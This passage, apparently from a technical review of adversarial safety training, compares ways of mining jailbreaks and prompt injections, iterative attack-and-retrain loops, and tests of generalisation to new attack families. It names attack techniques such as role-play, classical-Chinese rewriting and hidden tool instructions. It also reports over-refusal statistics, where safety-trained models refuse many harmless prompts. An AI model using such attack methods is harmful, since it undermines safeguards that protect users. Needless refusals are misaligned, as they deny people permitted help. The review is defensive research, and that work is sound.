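*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* shows that filtered data can strongly affect a chat model. For each of the two Llama models, the researchers compared training on the hardest half of the mined jailbreak prompts with training on a random half. They also trained versions on harmful prompts alternating one for one with adversarial benign prompts, and a control version on the same number of plain benign prompts. The table gives results on WildJailbreak's test prompts.

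| Training data | 8B: attack success | 8B: adversarial benign prompts refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: adversarial benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Plain benign prompts (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
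| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Trained without benign examples, the larger model became much safer but refused more than 80% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Refusals of plain harmless requests also rose, from 4.5% to 32.0% on the larger model and from 5.1% to 55.1% on the smaller one. About 1,200 training prompts were enough to cause this.

The damage seems to come mainly from every prompt being harmful, since a random half did almost as much damage as the hardest half. Choosing the hardest prompts made a clearer difference once the training data included benign prompts. On the larger model, the hardest half lowered attack success by 2.8 percentage points compared with the random half, but raised refusals of adversarial benign prompts by 19 points. On the smaller model, the differences were 3.4 and 13.8 points.

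Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of prompts the model receives. If disguised harmful and disguised harmless prompts were equally common, the hardest half would be the better choice for the larger model only if one harmful answer did more damage than about seven needless refusals. If there were nine disguised harmless prompts for every disguised harmful one, the threshold would rise to about 61 refusals. That may be reasonable when the harmful answer helps someone build a biological weapon, but it is hard to justify when the answer is a rude joke.

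The researchers suggest that a random half includes easier-looking attacks, which teach the model finer distinctions. A simpler explanation is that the hardest half shifts the model further towards safe responses because its prompts have a higher harmful rate. By a rough calculation from the published distribution for the larger model, the average rate was about 38% in the hardest half and 21% in the random half. Training on more of the random prompts might have produced a similar result. The order of training also differed, because the hardest half ran from hardest to easiest while the random half was shuffled. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

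Mixing in benign prompts also has a drawback for safety. On jailbreaks from WildGuardMix, the larger model's attack success rate was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after training on the hardest half with benign prompts, and 4.4% after training on the random half with benign prompts. The random-half model was therefore slightly less safe than the original on this test, although the paper describes attack success for all the mixed versions as well below the original's on all three of its safety tests. On the third test, ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, the mixed versions of the larger model gave almost no harmful answers.

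Small differences in these results are weak evidence. The control version of the smaller model had no safety training, yet its attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 20.1% to 11.8%. Fine-tuning can evidently move these rates by several points for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, and the paper lists only one random seed. The advantage of the hardest half in the mixed versions is more credible because it appears in both models.

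Both models belong to the Llama 3 family, so other models may respond differently. The random half also came from prompts that had passed the mixed-outcome filter, so *Self-Mined Hardness* compares two filtered sets, not a filtered set with an unfiltered one.

### Errors compared with a random sample

A closer test of the filter comes from question answering. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned paid workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some workers received a bonus for each question that fooled the language model BERT, while others wrote questions without a model. (A further group tried to fool a different model.)

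The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions, with the same number of questions from each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions from workers who were trying to fool it, whether or not they had succeeded. The third came from workers who had no model to fool. Comparing the first two sets nearly isolates the effect of keeping only the questions that BERT got wrong.

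The next table gives the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over the individual test results. RoBERTa is a model similar to BERT. "Original data" means 23,100 ordinary questions from an existing dataset.

| Training data | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
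| Random questions from the same workers | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Questions written without a model | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Original data + questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Original data + random questions from the same workers | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original data + questions written without a model | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Training RoBERTa on questions from workers who were trying to fool BERT clearly improved its performance on adversarial tests. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT brought no further benefit on those tests and made RoBERTa worse on all twelve other tests. Adding these questions to the original data gave a lower average on the twelve tests than using the original data alone. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

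Wrong labels could explain part of the damage. The researchers had other workers check about 20% of the questions and discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20% of those checked were faulty. Some faulty questions probably remained, and a model is likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

The filter also changed what the questions were about. In validation sets of equal size, 148 questions began with "when" in the set written without a model, 103 in the random sample from workers trying to fool BERT, and 50 in the set of questions that did fool it. BERT was probably good at dates, so the filter removed many date questions. A jailbreak filter would similarly remove most examples of any attack family that the target model already resists, leaving little in the training data to preserve that resistance.

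AFLite gave better results. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI that it kept and tested the model on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that judge sentence pairs by shared words or similar structure. Accuracy on the three parts of HANS was 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. Training on a random third of SNLI gave lower scores than either. On two other collections of tests, filtering made little consistent difference.

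AFLite may do better because it retrains its classifiers in every round on the remaining items. If filtering has reversed a clue, the new classifiers can learn the reversed version, and the algorithm then removes the items that follow it. This tends to make the clue useless in both directions, whereas a single pass that keeps a fixed model's errors can leave it reversed.

The HANS results may also overstate the filter's benefit. Le Bras and colleagues used only pairs in which one sentence does not imply the other, so a model that had become less likely to answer "implies" would score higher without understanding more. Measuring attack success without measuring over-refusal has a similar problem.

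Filtering can also remove too much. The best image model scored 10.4% on a set of difficult images when trained on 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, selected by AFLite. It scored 8.5% when trained on a random 40% and 20.6% when trained on all of ImageNet. AFLite therefore gained 1.9 percentage points over random selection, but using all the images gained another 10.2.

### How a few refusals become a rule

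Even a small number of hard samples may matter in a large training set, as *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The researchers studied Tülu 3, an open chat model whose developer, Ai2, has published the training data. Tülu 3 refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13, although the phone had been on sale for two years by its base model's training cutoff. The researchers searched the published data for the phone's name and found several examples in which the assistant refused to give technical details about it. These examples were apparently meant to teach the model not to reveal confidential information, but the model learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13.

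The paper doesn't attribute this to a difficulty filter, and a keyword search alone cannot prove the cause. But a filter that keeps only successful jailbreaks also produces data in which a phrase or style of prompt appears only with refusals.

A related experiment provides causal evidence. About 250 examples in Tülu 3's data correct questions with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejected true premises in questions of the same form, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained further models with different numbers of these examples and of similar questions with true premises. Removing the false-premise examples or adding correctly answered true-premise questions reduced the unwanted denials. Every model still rejected more than 90% of false premises.

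Very few examples can be enough to teach a model an unintended association. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's training data, about 0.02%, are about its identity, but the model sometimes claimed that Ai2 had also created other companies' models. Later training didn't reliably remove such associations. Murray and colleagues measured several after preference training and reinforcement learning and found that some had weakened and others had strengthened. The associations also appeared in the largest version of Tülu 3 (405 billion parameters). The experiments that changed the data did not include the full reinforcement learning stage, so the final size of the effect is hard to predict.

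### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep some easy items. If the developer adds nine prompts that the old guard model labels correctly for every one it gets wrong, a model that reverses the old model's answers is right on only 10% of the training set. The share of wrong labels in the example also falls from 41% to about 4%.

Easy items teach a model little while it handles them correctly, but they matter once training does damage. If the new model starts to mislabel easy prompts, their loss rises and pushes it back toward the correct labels. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, RoBERTa scored 41.4% on ordinary questions from the original dataset after training only on questions that had fooled BERT, and 72.6% when the training also included the original data. This protection did not extend to the twelve tests from other sources, so easy items should resemble the prompts the model will receive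 in use. Adding easy items also does not remove wrong labels, which keep a large influence because the model's predictions continue to differ from them.

There is strong evidence for including harmless prompts in hostile form to reduce over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness*, adding them cut the larger model's refusals of such prompts by 35 percentage points with the hardest half and 49 with the random half. WildTeaming had much lower refusal rates with tens of thousands of these prompts, which suggests that the 1,200 in *Self-Mined Hardness* may be too few, although WildTeaming also started from a base model, which may also explain the difference.

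Harmful and benign prompts can influence training unequally even when there are equal numbers of each. *Self-Mined Hardness* dropped benign prompts that the model always refused but didn't otherwise select them for difficulty. Based on the published refusal rates, the larger model refused the retained benign prompts an estimated 9% of the time before training. The hardest harmful prompts had an average failure rate of about 38%, so they probably pushed the model towards caution about four times as strongly as the benign prompts pushed it towards helping. Choosing benign prompts that the model often refuses might restore the balance, but the paper doesn't test this.

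Wrong labels need a separate check, which the filter makes easier by gathering most of them in one place. In the guard model example, a developer who relabelled only the 4,688 retained prompts would examine less than 5% of the dataset but cover 1,944 of its 2,000 wrong labels. If the new labels were 95% accurate, the share of errors among the retained prompts would fall from 41% to 5%. People should do the relabelling, or a judge that differs from the target model, since a similar model is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

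Some disputed prompts have no clear answer. Removing them all would make the labels cleaner but might also remove the best-disguised attacks. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more judgements on such items and training a model to predict how people's opinions divide. A guard model would then learn, for example, that 60% of annotators consider a prompt harmful, instead of treating the majority's view as certain.

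Recalibration adjusts a guard model's scores or threshold after training. In the original example, filtering multiplied the odds of harm by five, so a score of 83% on the filtered data corresponds to a true risk of 50%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 83% would correct for this if the filter had changed only the proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. A developer can't assume that, so they should measure the false-flag rate on a random sample of ordinary traffic. Harmful prompts may be too rare in that sample to give a useful miss rate, so measuring the miss rate requires a separate collection of attacks.

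A new threshold cannot change the order in which a guard model ranks prompts. If the model has learned to treat role-play as a sign that a prompt is harmless, or to rank a harmless story as more dangerous than a real attack, no threshold will correct that mistake. Recalibration does not correct a reward model's rankings either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. For chat models and reward models, the developer has to correct the training data itself.

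## What happens when attack and training are repeated

Because a newly trained model can have new weaknesses, many developers attack it and train again. One round of this loop has five steps:

1. Attack the current model with disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless.
2. Judge the results and keep the attacks that succeed.
3. Add those attacks to the training data, with the correct labels or responses.
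4. Train on the data to get the next version of the model.
5. Test that version on older attacks and ordinary prompts, then stop or return to step 1.

If θ_t stands for the model's parameters in round t, the training step is

θ_(t+1) = the parameters that minimise the loss on attacks against θ_t and on any data kept from earlier rounds

Step 4 corrects the failures of version t, but nobody has yet looked for those of version t + 1, so the training data is always one version behind.

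Developers can choose how often to generate new attacks. With fixed data, they attack the model once and train on the result. With periodic rounds, they freeze the model, collect a batch of attacks, retrain, and attack the new version. In fully online training, they generate attacks against the latest parameters throughout training. This keeps the attacks relevant, but the attacker has to run the whole time.

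### Loops with human attackers

In early versions of the loop, people wrote the attacks. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) borrowed the idea from research on writing secure software. They trained a classifier to recognise offensive comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, then asked paid workers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They collected 1,000 such messages in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after each round on all the data so far. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a model.

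The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages, in percent.

| Test set | Original classifier | Trained on ordinary offensive messages | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Attacks from round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Attacks from round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Attacks from round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

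The original classifier and the latest version always score zero on the newest attacks, however good they are, because a message counted as an attack only if it fooled both. Developers therefore need other ways to measure progress, such as the effort it takes to find an attack. The workers earned fewer points in each round, which suggests that the classifier was getting harder to fool. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of the workers' attacks in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3, while the share containing the word "not" rose from 5.8% to 9.8%.

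Against the latest attacks, the model scored 59.9% after training on the three rounds of attacks, compared with 13.7% after training on the same number of ordinary messages. Training on the attacks also lowered its score on Wikipedia comments by 5.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for the ordinary messages.

Part of what each round finds is a quirk of one particular model. The workers in round 3 did not have to fool the version from round 1, and its F1 score of 32.1% means that it caught at least 19% of their attacks. Its successor missed all of them, although it was trained on the same data and more. Forgetting could explain some of this difference, but the rules selected messages that the successor missed, so almost any other model would have caught a few of them.

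*Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the ANLI dataset of sentence pairs, dealt with this problem by using several models. Writers in the first round attacked one BERT model. For the second round, the researchers trained several stronger RoBERTa models, partly on the attacks from the first round, and picked one at random for each turn so that a writer could no longer rely on the weaknesses of a single model. They also recorded the number of tries and seconds each confirmed success took, which is more useful than a score that is zero by definition.

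### Fixed data compared with fresh attacks

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and fresh data directly. It replaces the human writers with an attacker model that draws on a growing pool of disguise strategies, and uses the attacker's prompts to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

The attacker rewrites each plain prompt up to 20 times and stops as soon as the guard model gives the wrong label. For a harmful prompt, that means the label "safe". For a harmless prompt, it means "unsafe". A second language model then discards any rewrite that has changed the task or its true label, and the others inherit the label of the plain prompt. The guard model learns from both versions of each prompt:

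loss = loss on the disguised prompt + loss on the plain prompt

The system searches for rewrites that the guard model mislabels, but if the model labels all 20 correctly, the last one still enters the training data. As the guard model improves, more of its training data consists of prompts it already labels correctly, which should limit the distortions that a strict filter would cause.

Training takes 20 rounds of 500 examples each. Each round has 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts, each in a disguised and a plain version, so the guard model trains on only 500 disguised harmful prompts in total. Qi and colleagues call this online training, though strictly speaking it consists of very short rounds of about 16 parameter updates each.

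They trained four other versions with the same amount of data and the same attack budget. The next table shows unsafe recall, the share of harmful prompts that a guard model flags, averaged over nine public tests.

| Training | Unsafe recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before this training | 84.7% |
| Fixed dataset from the final attacker (200 strategies) | 89.6% |
| Fresh attacks, attacker fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
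| Fresh attacks, attacker fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Fresh attacks, growing pool, no feedback from the guard model to the pool | 91.7% |
| Full system | 95.0% |

The fixed dataset accounts for 4.9 of the 10.3 points gained. Generating new attacks against the current guard model with the same 200 strategies adds 2.9 points, and letting the attacker change in response to the guard model adds another 2.5. A growing pool of strategies without that feedback did slightly worse than a large fixed pool, perhaps because the early rounds had fewer strategies. New attacks seem to help, but a developer who can't run an attacker throughout training could still get almost half of the benefit from the fixed dataset. The exact shares are uncertain because the differences are only a few points and the published settings list a single random seed.

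A guard model that flags everything would also get perfect recall. The full system passed 80.0% of the harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors, a test whose harmless requests resemble its harmful ones. That share fell to 59.0% when Qi and colleagues left the harmless training prompts undisguised and to 25.0% when they removed those prompts. Even on PIQA, a set of practical everyday questions, the same changes lowered the pass rate from 98.8% to 81.5% and 58.2%, respectively. Both changes raised unsafe recall, so they would have looked like improvements in a loop that tracked only recall.

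### Attackers that settle on a few tricks

An attacker model can also learn from its successes through reinforcement learning. But if it gets the same reward for repeating a trick as for finding a new one, training makes whatever already works more common, until most of its attacks use the same trick. These attacks pass the filter because they still succeed, so the target model learns to refuse that one trick.

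*Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu et al., 2025) tested a safeguard against this collapse. The researchers used two copies of Qwen2-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, one as the attacker and the other as the target. In each of three iterations, they first trained the attacker with GRPO. An attack earned 1 point if it had the right format and a guard model classified the target's response as unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The trained attacker then wrote new prompts. The researchers sent each prompt to the target n times and kept it if it succeeded in at least half of those tries.

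This filter and the mixed-outcome rule keep very different prompts. If n were 8, a jailbreak that always succeeds would always pass the filter, but one with a true success rate of 10% would pass only about 0.5% of the time, even though a persistent user could make it work within a few dozen tries.

The target model then trained on the retained attacks and an equal number of ordinary prompts, also with GRPO. It earned a point for refusing an attack or answering an ordinary prompt. A response counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list of common refusals. This check takes little compute and is consistent, but a response that apologised and then gave harmful instructions could also count as a refusal.

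At first, GRPO can't learn from attacks that always succeed. Dai and colleagues reduced this problem by briefly fine-tuning the target model on refusals before the first iteration. Without this step and a similar warm-up for the attacker, the final attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench, a public test of harmful requests with images, was 42.0% instead of 3.0%.

To detect collapse, the researchers measured

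diversity = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of generated attacks

They stopped training when this score fell by 10% or when the target model refused 5% of the harmless prompts in a validation set. The table gives attack success rates on two tests and refusals of questions from MMMU, a general exam with images.

| Version | JailBreakV-28k | MM-SafetyBench | MMMU questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
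| Before the first iteration | 12.0% | 42.8% | 0.1% |
| After one iteration | 2.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| After two iterations | 1.3% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| After three iterations | 0.6% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Full system without the diversity check | 9.1% | 37.4% | 10.3% |
| Full system without the over-refusal check | 0.6% | 3.2% | 13.3% |

Without the diversity check, the attacker earned high rewards, but the target model ended only slightly safer on MM-SafetyBench than it began. Besides preventing repetition, the check served as a stopping rule, so removing it probably led to longer training. That would help explain why refusals of harmless questions rose to 10.3%.

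The first iteration brought most of the improvement. On MM-SafetyBench, it lowered attack success by 37.6 percentage points, and the next two iterations together lowered it by another 2.2. Those later gains may come from additional data rather than repetition. Each iteration used a new third of the source data, so the final model had learned from about three times as much material as the model after one iteration. Dai and colleagues did not compare three iterations with a single iteration on all the data.

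Their similarity measure compares the text of the prompts, so it can miss a collapse in which the attacker repeats one trick in different words. Qi and colleagues instead reject new strategies whose embeddings are too similar to those already in the attacker's pool. Old strategies stay available in the pool, although the attacker may still use some far more than others.

### Forgetting earlier attacks

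The trained model can also forget how to resist earlier attacks, especially if a difficulty filter drops the ones it already resists. A chat model that learns to resist role-play attacks in the first round and trains only on translation attacks in the second might be vulnerable to role-play again in the third. The loop could keep alternating between the two attacks without making the model much safer.

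The obvious remedy is to keep the old data, as Ming and colleagues do for the guard model of Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. Each round of their loop starts with a failure in production instead of an automated attack. The company's security staff confirm that the guard model fails to detect a new jailbreak technique or a new type of harmful content, and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 related examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.

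The deployed guard model labels each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guard model gives at least one wrong label or has an average confidence of 80% or less. Ming and colleagues keep all the hard examples and a smaller number of easy ones, 50–70% of the batch in total. They then train a new guard model from the base model on all the examples kept so far, so they can discard a bad round without lasting damage.

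The next table gives F1 scores, in percent, for six threats over the six rounds. The test sets consist mostly of real traffic.

| Threat, in order of training | First version | Just before its own round | Just after its own round | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
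| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

No score fell by more than 0.6 points between a threat's own round and the final version. Scores on six general safety tests stayed about the same or rose, so the guard model lost very little of its earlier ability. The second and third columns show that the company has to keep repeating the process, because five rounds of training on other threats raised the score for mathematical notation by only about 11 points, while one round on that threat raised it by another 28.

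Keeping all the old data may not prevent forgetting completely. In the fifth round, which dealt with role-play, ordinary fine-tuning left the scores for the four earlier threats 1.5 to 2.0 points below the previous version's. Each version starts again from the base model, so the drop could be random variation between training runs. A further stage of GRPO on all the accumulated data brought three of the four scores back to within about half a point of the previous version's, or higher, and the fourth (classical Chinese) to more than a point above it. But it also lowered the score for mathematical notation, which the guard model had not yet trained on, from 73.2% to 68.7%, so more training on known threats evidently doesn't always help with unknown ones.

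The easy examples also mattered. For the two threats they studied in detail, Ming and colleagues compared several ways of selecting examples from the same batch.

| Examples kept | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| Hard, plus easy examples mostly from the label it handles worse | 2,980 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 97.3 |
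| Hard, plus easy examples mostly from the label it handles better | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |

The old guard model missed most requests for help with gambling, so most of the hard examples were harmful. Training on them alone made the new guard model flag 8.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.5% for the chosen version. Adding easy harmless examples corrected this. The number of examples can't explain the whole difference, because the version in the third row had more examples than the one in the fourth row and still did worse. These results are good evidence against training on hard samples alone, but weaker evidence for filtering at all, since training on the whole batch worked about as well. The filter's main benefit was a smaller dataset, which saves computing time in every later round because the old data stays in.

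Before deployment, Ming and colleagues require an F1 score of at least 95% on the new threat and allow a drop of at most 5 points on any earlier one. Testing on earlier threats is useful even when the loop keeps its old data. Dinan and colleagues also trained on all previous rounds, yet their third version scored 2.3 points lower than their second on attacks from round 2.

Qi and colleagues train each round's guard model from the previous version instead of starting again. When they tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the guard model, later guard models resisted earlier attackers better, so forgetting seems to have been limited over their 20 short rounds. Both models change during the loop, so a change in the attack success rate could come from either one. Testing every attacker against every guard model separates the two effects, because one model can be held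 fixed while the other varies.

### When another model takes the attacks

Running thousands of attacks against a very large model is expensive, so a developer may attack a smaller one instead. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes such a loop for prompt injections. In each task, a user makes a harmless request that requires the model to read a document through a tool, and the document contains a hidden instruction to misuse a second tool. The attacker, Nemotron 3 Super, rewrites the instruction until the target model, Nemotron 3 Nano, follows it. NVIDIA trains a specialised version of Ultra, called a teacher, on the successful attacks, and the final Ultra model learns from this teacher and several others.

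Nano has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token, compared with 550 billion and 55 billion for Ultra. An attack that is hard for Nano to resist may be easy for Ultra. If Nano follows an injected instruction 60% of the time but Ultra, the model in training, follows it only 1% of the time, few groups of responses will contain a failure to learn from.

An attacker that practises on a smaller model can also miss attacks that work only on a larger one. One that practised on GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, would have been unlikely to keep using the encoded requests that worked on GPT-4. The same could happen with injected instructions that are too complicated for Nano to carry out.

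Developers can fix the first problem by running the finished attacks on the model in training and dropping those it already resists. To find attacks that work only on a larger model, they have to attack the larger model itself for at least part of the data. A small share of the data may be enough to show whether the smaller model is a reasonable substitute.

NVIDIA's success criterion needs no judge model, because a program checks whether the model has called the tool named in the injected instruction with the specified inputs. But the criterion counts every other outcome as resistance, including a wrong answer to the user's question. This could matter because *On Task, Off Track* (2026) found that a model trained against prompt injection followed 3.2% of ordinary injected instructions but 36.7% of those meant to make it get the user's task wrong.

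### When the attacker stops succeeding

In Adv-RM, the attack on the reward model failed after two rounds. Such a failure could mean that the trained model has become robust, that the attacker has collapsed, or that the attacker was too weak to find the remaining failures. The success rate inside the loop is low in all three cases, so a low rate alone is not enough reason to end the loop.

Testing with an outside attacker can help show whether a model's resistance extends beyond the attacker it was trained against. Qi and colleagues tested their attacker on four chat models from two other systems, Lifelong Safety Alignment and MAGIC, which had both trained an attacker and a defending model against each other. With up to 60 attempts per request, it succeeded on 92–100% of requests. The defending models may well have learned to resist their own attackers, but that resistance did not extend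 to this one. Attack families that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training also succeeded 26% of the time against a guard model from DARWIN itself.

Sangfor's loop is less exposed to this problem because its threats come from customers, security staff and published research as well as internal testing. It still depends on what people notice and on what the generating models can write. Between April and June 2026, the loop handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The generating models wrote poor examples for it, and the company's staff took over after two failed attempts. AdaptiveGuard, a rival system that Ming and colleagues tested, retrains only when a detector flags unusual inputs. False claims about territory look like ordinary text, so the detector never flagged them, and the system's F1 score on them stayed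 at 18.8%.

Testing with a strong outside attacker is incomplete if the developer records only whether the attacker succeeds. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training against prompt injection, also reports how much effort each success took. The attacker had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 test cases.

| Model | Attack success rate | Average attempts per success | Average cost per success |
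|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | 26 | $0.88 |
| With Meta-SecAlign, another defence | 78.8% | 109 | $5.92 |
| With SecPO | 8.8% | 227 | $34.90 |

Meta-SecAlign raised the average cost of a successful attack nearly sevenfold, although it barely lowered the success rate. The averages leave out failed attacks, and those for SecPO rest on only seven successes, so the figure of $34.90 is rough. A developer who tracked the cost of a successful attack each round could see progress even while almost every attack still eventually succeeded.

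## Whether training on known attacks protects against new ones

A model can resist every attack in its training data and still fail on others, so the meaning of a low attack success rate depends on how the test attacks differ from the training attacks. Suppose a developer has trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests written as stories, including the story about cutting down a stop sign. The developer could then run four tests.

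| Test | Example | What a low attack success rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| New requests in a known attack family | A story that asks how to break into a parked car | The model recognises the technique whatever the request |
| Held-out attack family | The stop-sign request in a little-used language | Some protection carries over to another technique |
| Ordinary rephrasing | A plain but roundabout question about taking down street signs | The model responds to the user's aim and not just to certain words |
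| Adaptive attacker | A person who keeps trying new prompts on the finished model | This attacker could not break the model with this much effort |

Researchers describe the test attacks as "new" or "out-of-distribution" in all four cases, which makes the results easy to confuse.

### New requests in known attack families

Training on known attacks protects best when a new prompt uses a known attack method and only the request is new. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) based a defence on this in *Rapid Response*. They argued that no method stops every jailbreak, so developers should watch for new ones and block each quickly.

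The researchers ran six published attack strategies on 100 harmful requests for training and a different 100 for testing. They used only one successful example of each strategy to build the defence. For each example, a language model wrote 1,000 attacks in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned a guard model on these imitations and on harmless chat prompts, and used it to screen prompts for three chat models, including GPT-4o.

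The attack success rate on new requests fell by an average of 99.6%. Across all tests, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time when the researchers used all the imitations, compared with about 12% when they only repeated the observed examples.

Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each strategy, such as ones with a different code or an extra instruction. The success rate of these altered attacks fell to 6.4% of its original level, compared with 0.4% for the unaltered strategies. The guard model had trained on the strategy behind each altered attack, although the paper calls these attacks out-of-distribution. The result therefore shows protection against variants of known attacks, not against new attack families.

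Another defence in the study used a language model to write text patterns that matched the observed attacks. After one example of each strategy, these patterns cut the attacks' success on new requests more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the guard model did. A pattern can catch a template's fixed wording without representing what the attack does, so a model may need to learn little to pass the easier test on new requests.

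Rapid response also cannot begin until a new attack has succeeded, or at least been observed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can do great damage.

### Attack families kept out of training

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, kept some attack styles and topics out of training. They built their dataset, Egida, by combining 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics with 18 published jailbreak styles and two that they produced with a language model. It contains 61,830 prompts. They trained on eleven styles and six broad groups of topics, and tested on the other nine styles and three groups.

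In one study, researchers took four chat models and kept, for each one, only the training prompts that drew an unsafe answer from it. They paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from an unrelated model and trained the chat model on these pairs with DPO, using between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model. On styles and topics not seen in training, attack success fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. For three of the four models, most of this drop came within the first 2,000 pairs.

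That is good evidence that some protection carries over to new attacks, but the test is narrower than the number of styles suggests. Seven of the nine are variants of one published method, and variants of another method appear in both training and testing.

It is less clear what the models learned. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of attack styles in the training data from one to twelve and found no significant overall benefit from variety, while the number of examples had a stronger effect. If the models were learning to recognise techniques, variety would probably have helped. They may partly have become more willing to refuse anything suspicious, since every training pair taught them to prefer a safe response. The larger Llama model was the safest of the four after training, and after about 4,000 pairs it also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious.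 But the other three models' refusal rates stayed roughly stable, so general caution can't explain the whole improvement.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* approaches the problem by teaching a model to ignore the disguise. The researchers put harmful requests into several kinds of jailbreak and kept the prompts that the model answered even though it refused the plain request. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. One version of the method trains the model to give the disguised prompt the same response that it gave to the plain one. The other version works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt:

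loss = average of ‖activations on the disguised prompt − original activations on the plain prompt‖²

The average covers every layer of the model and the text at the end that the two prompts share. Minimising this loss makes the model process the disguised request more as it originally processed the plain one.

Matching responses reduced successful attacks much more than matching activations did. On ClearHarm requests in jailbreak form, it lowered the attack success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The average success rate over two tests was 5.7%, which implies about 8.5% on the other test, drawn from WildGuardMix. Matching activations gave an average of 38.1%, but the model trained this way answered 88.3% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 75.5% after matching responses.

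The tests mix jailbreaks from training with unseen ones, so these rates combine protection against old and new attacks. For example, if half of the test jailbreaks came from training and never succeeded, an overall success rate of 2.9% would mean 5.8% on the unseen half. Still, the familiar jailbreaks alone could explain the drop from 67.8% only if they made up almost all of the test.

Guard models can also do very well on attack families held out of training. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) reports that training cut the success rate of such attacks from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. DARWIN's guard model did worse, with attacks from held-out families succeeding 26% of the time. The difference may depend on how closely the held-out families resemble the ones in training, so a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which families were in each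 set.

### Ordinary rephrasings

A harmful request can also succeed without any recognisable jailbreak technique. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) had a language model reword each of 100 harmful requests in about 1,000 ways, without telling it to get around safeguards. For 41% of the requests, at least one paraphrase drew a harmful response from GPT-4. When they used a set of related natural questions instead of close paraphrases, the figure was 82%.

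A request counts as a failure in these results if even one of its 1,000 wordings succeeds. A further experiment shows how much this rule matters. Each figure in the table is a share of the 100 requests.

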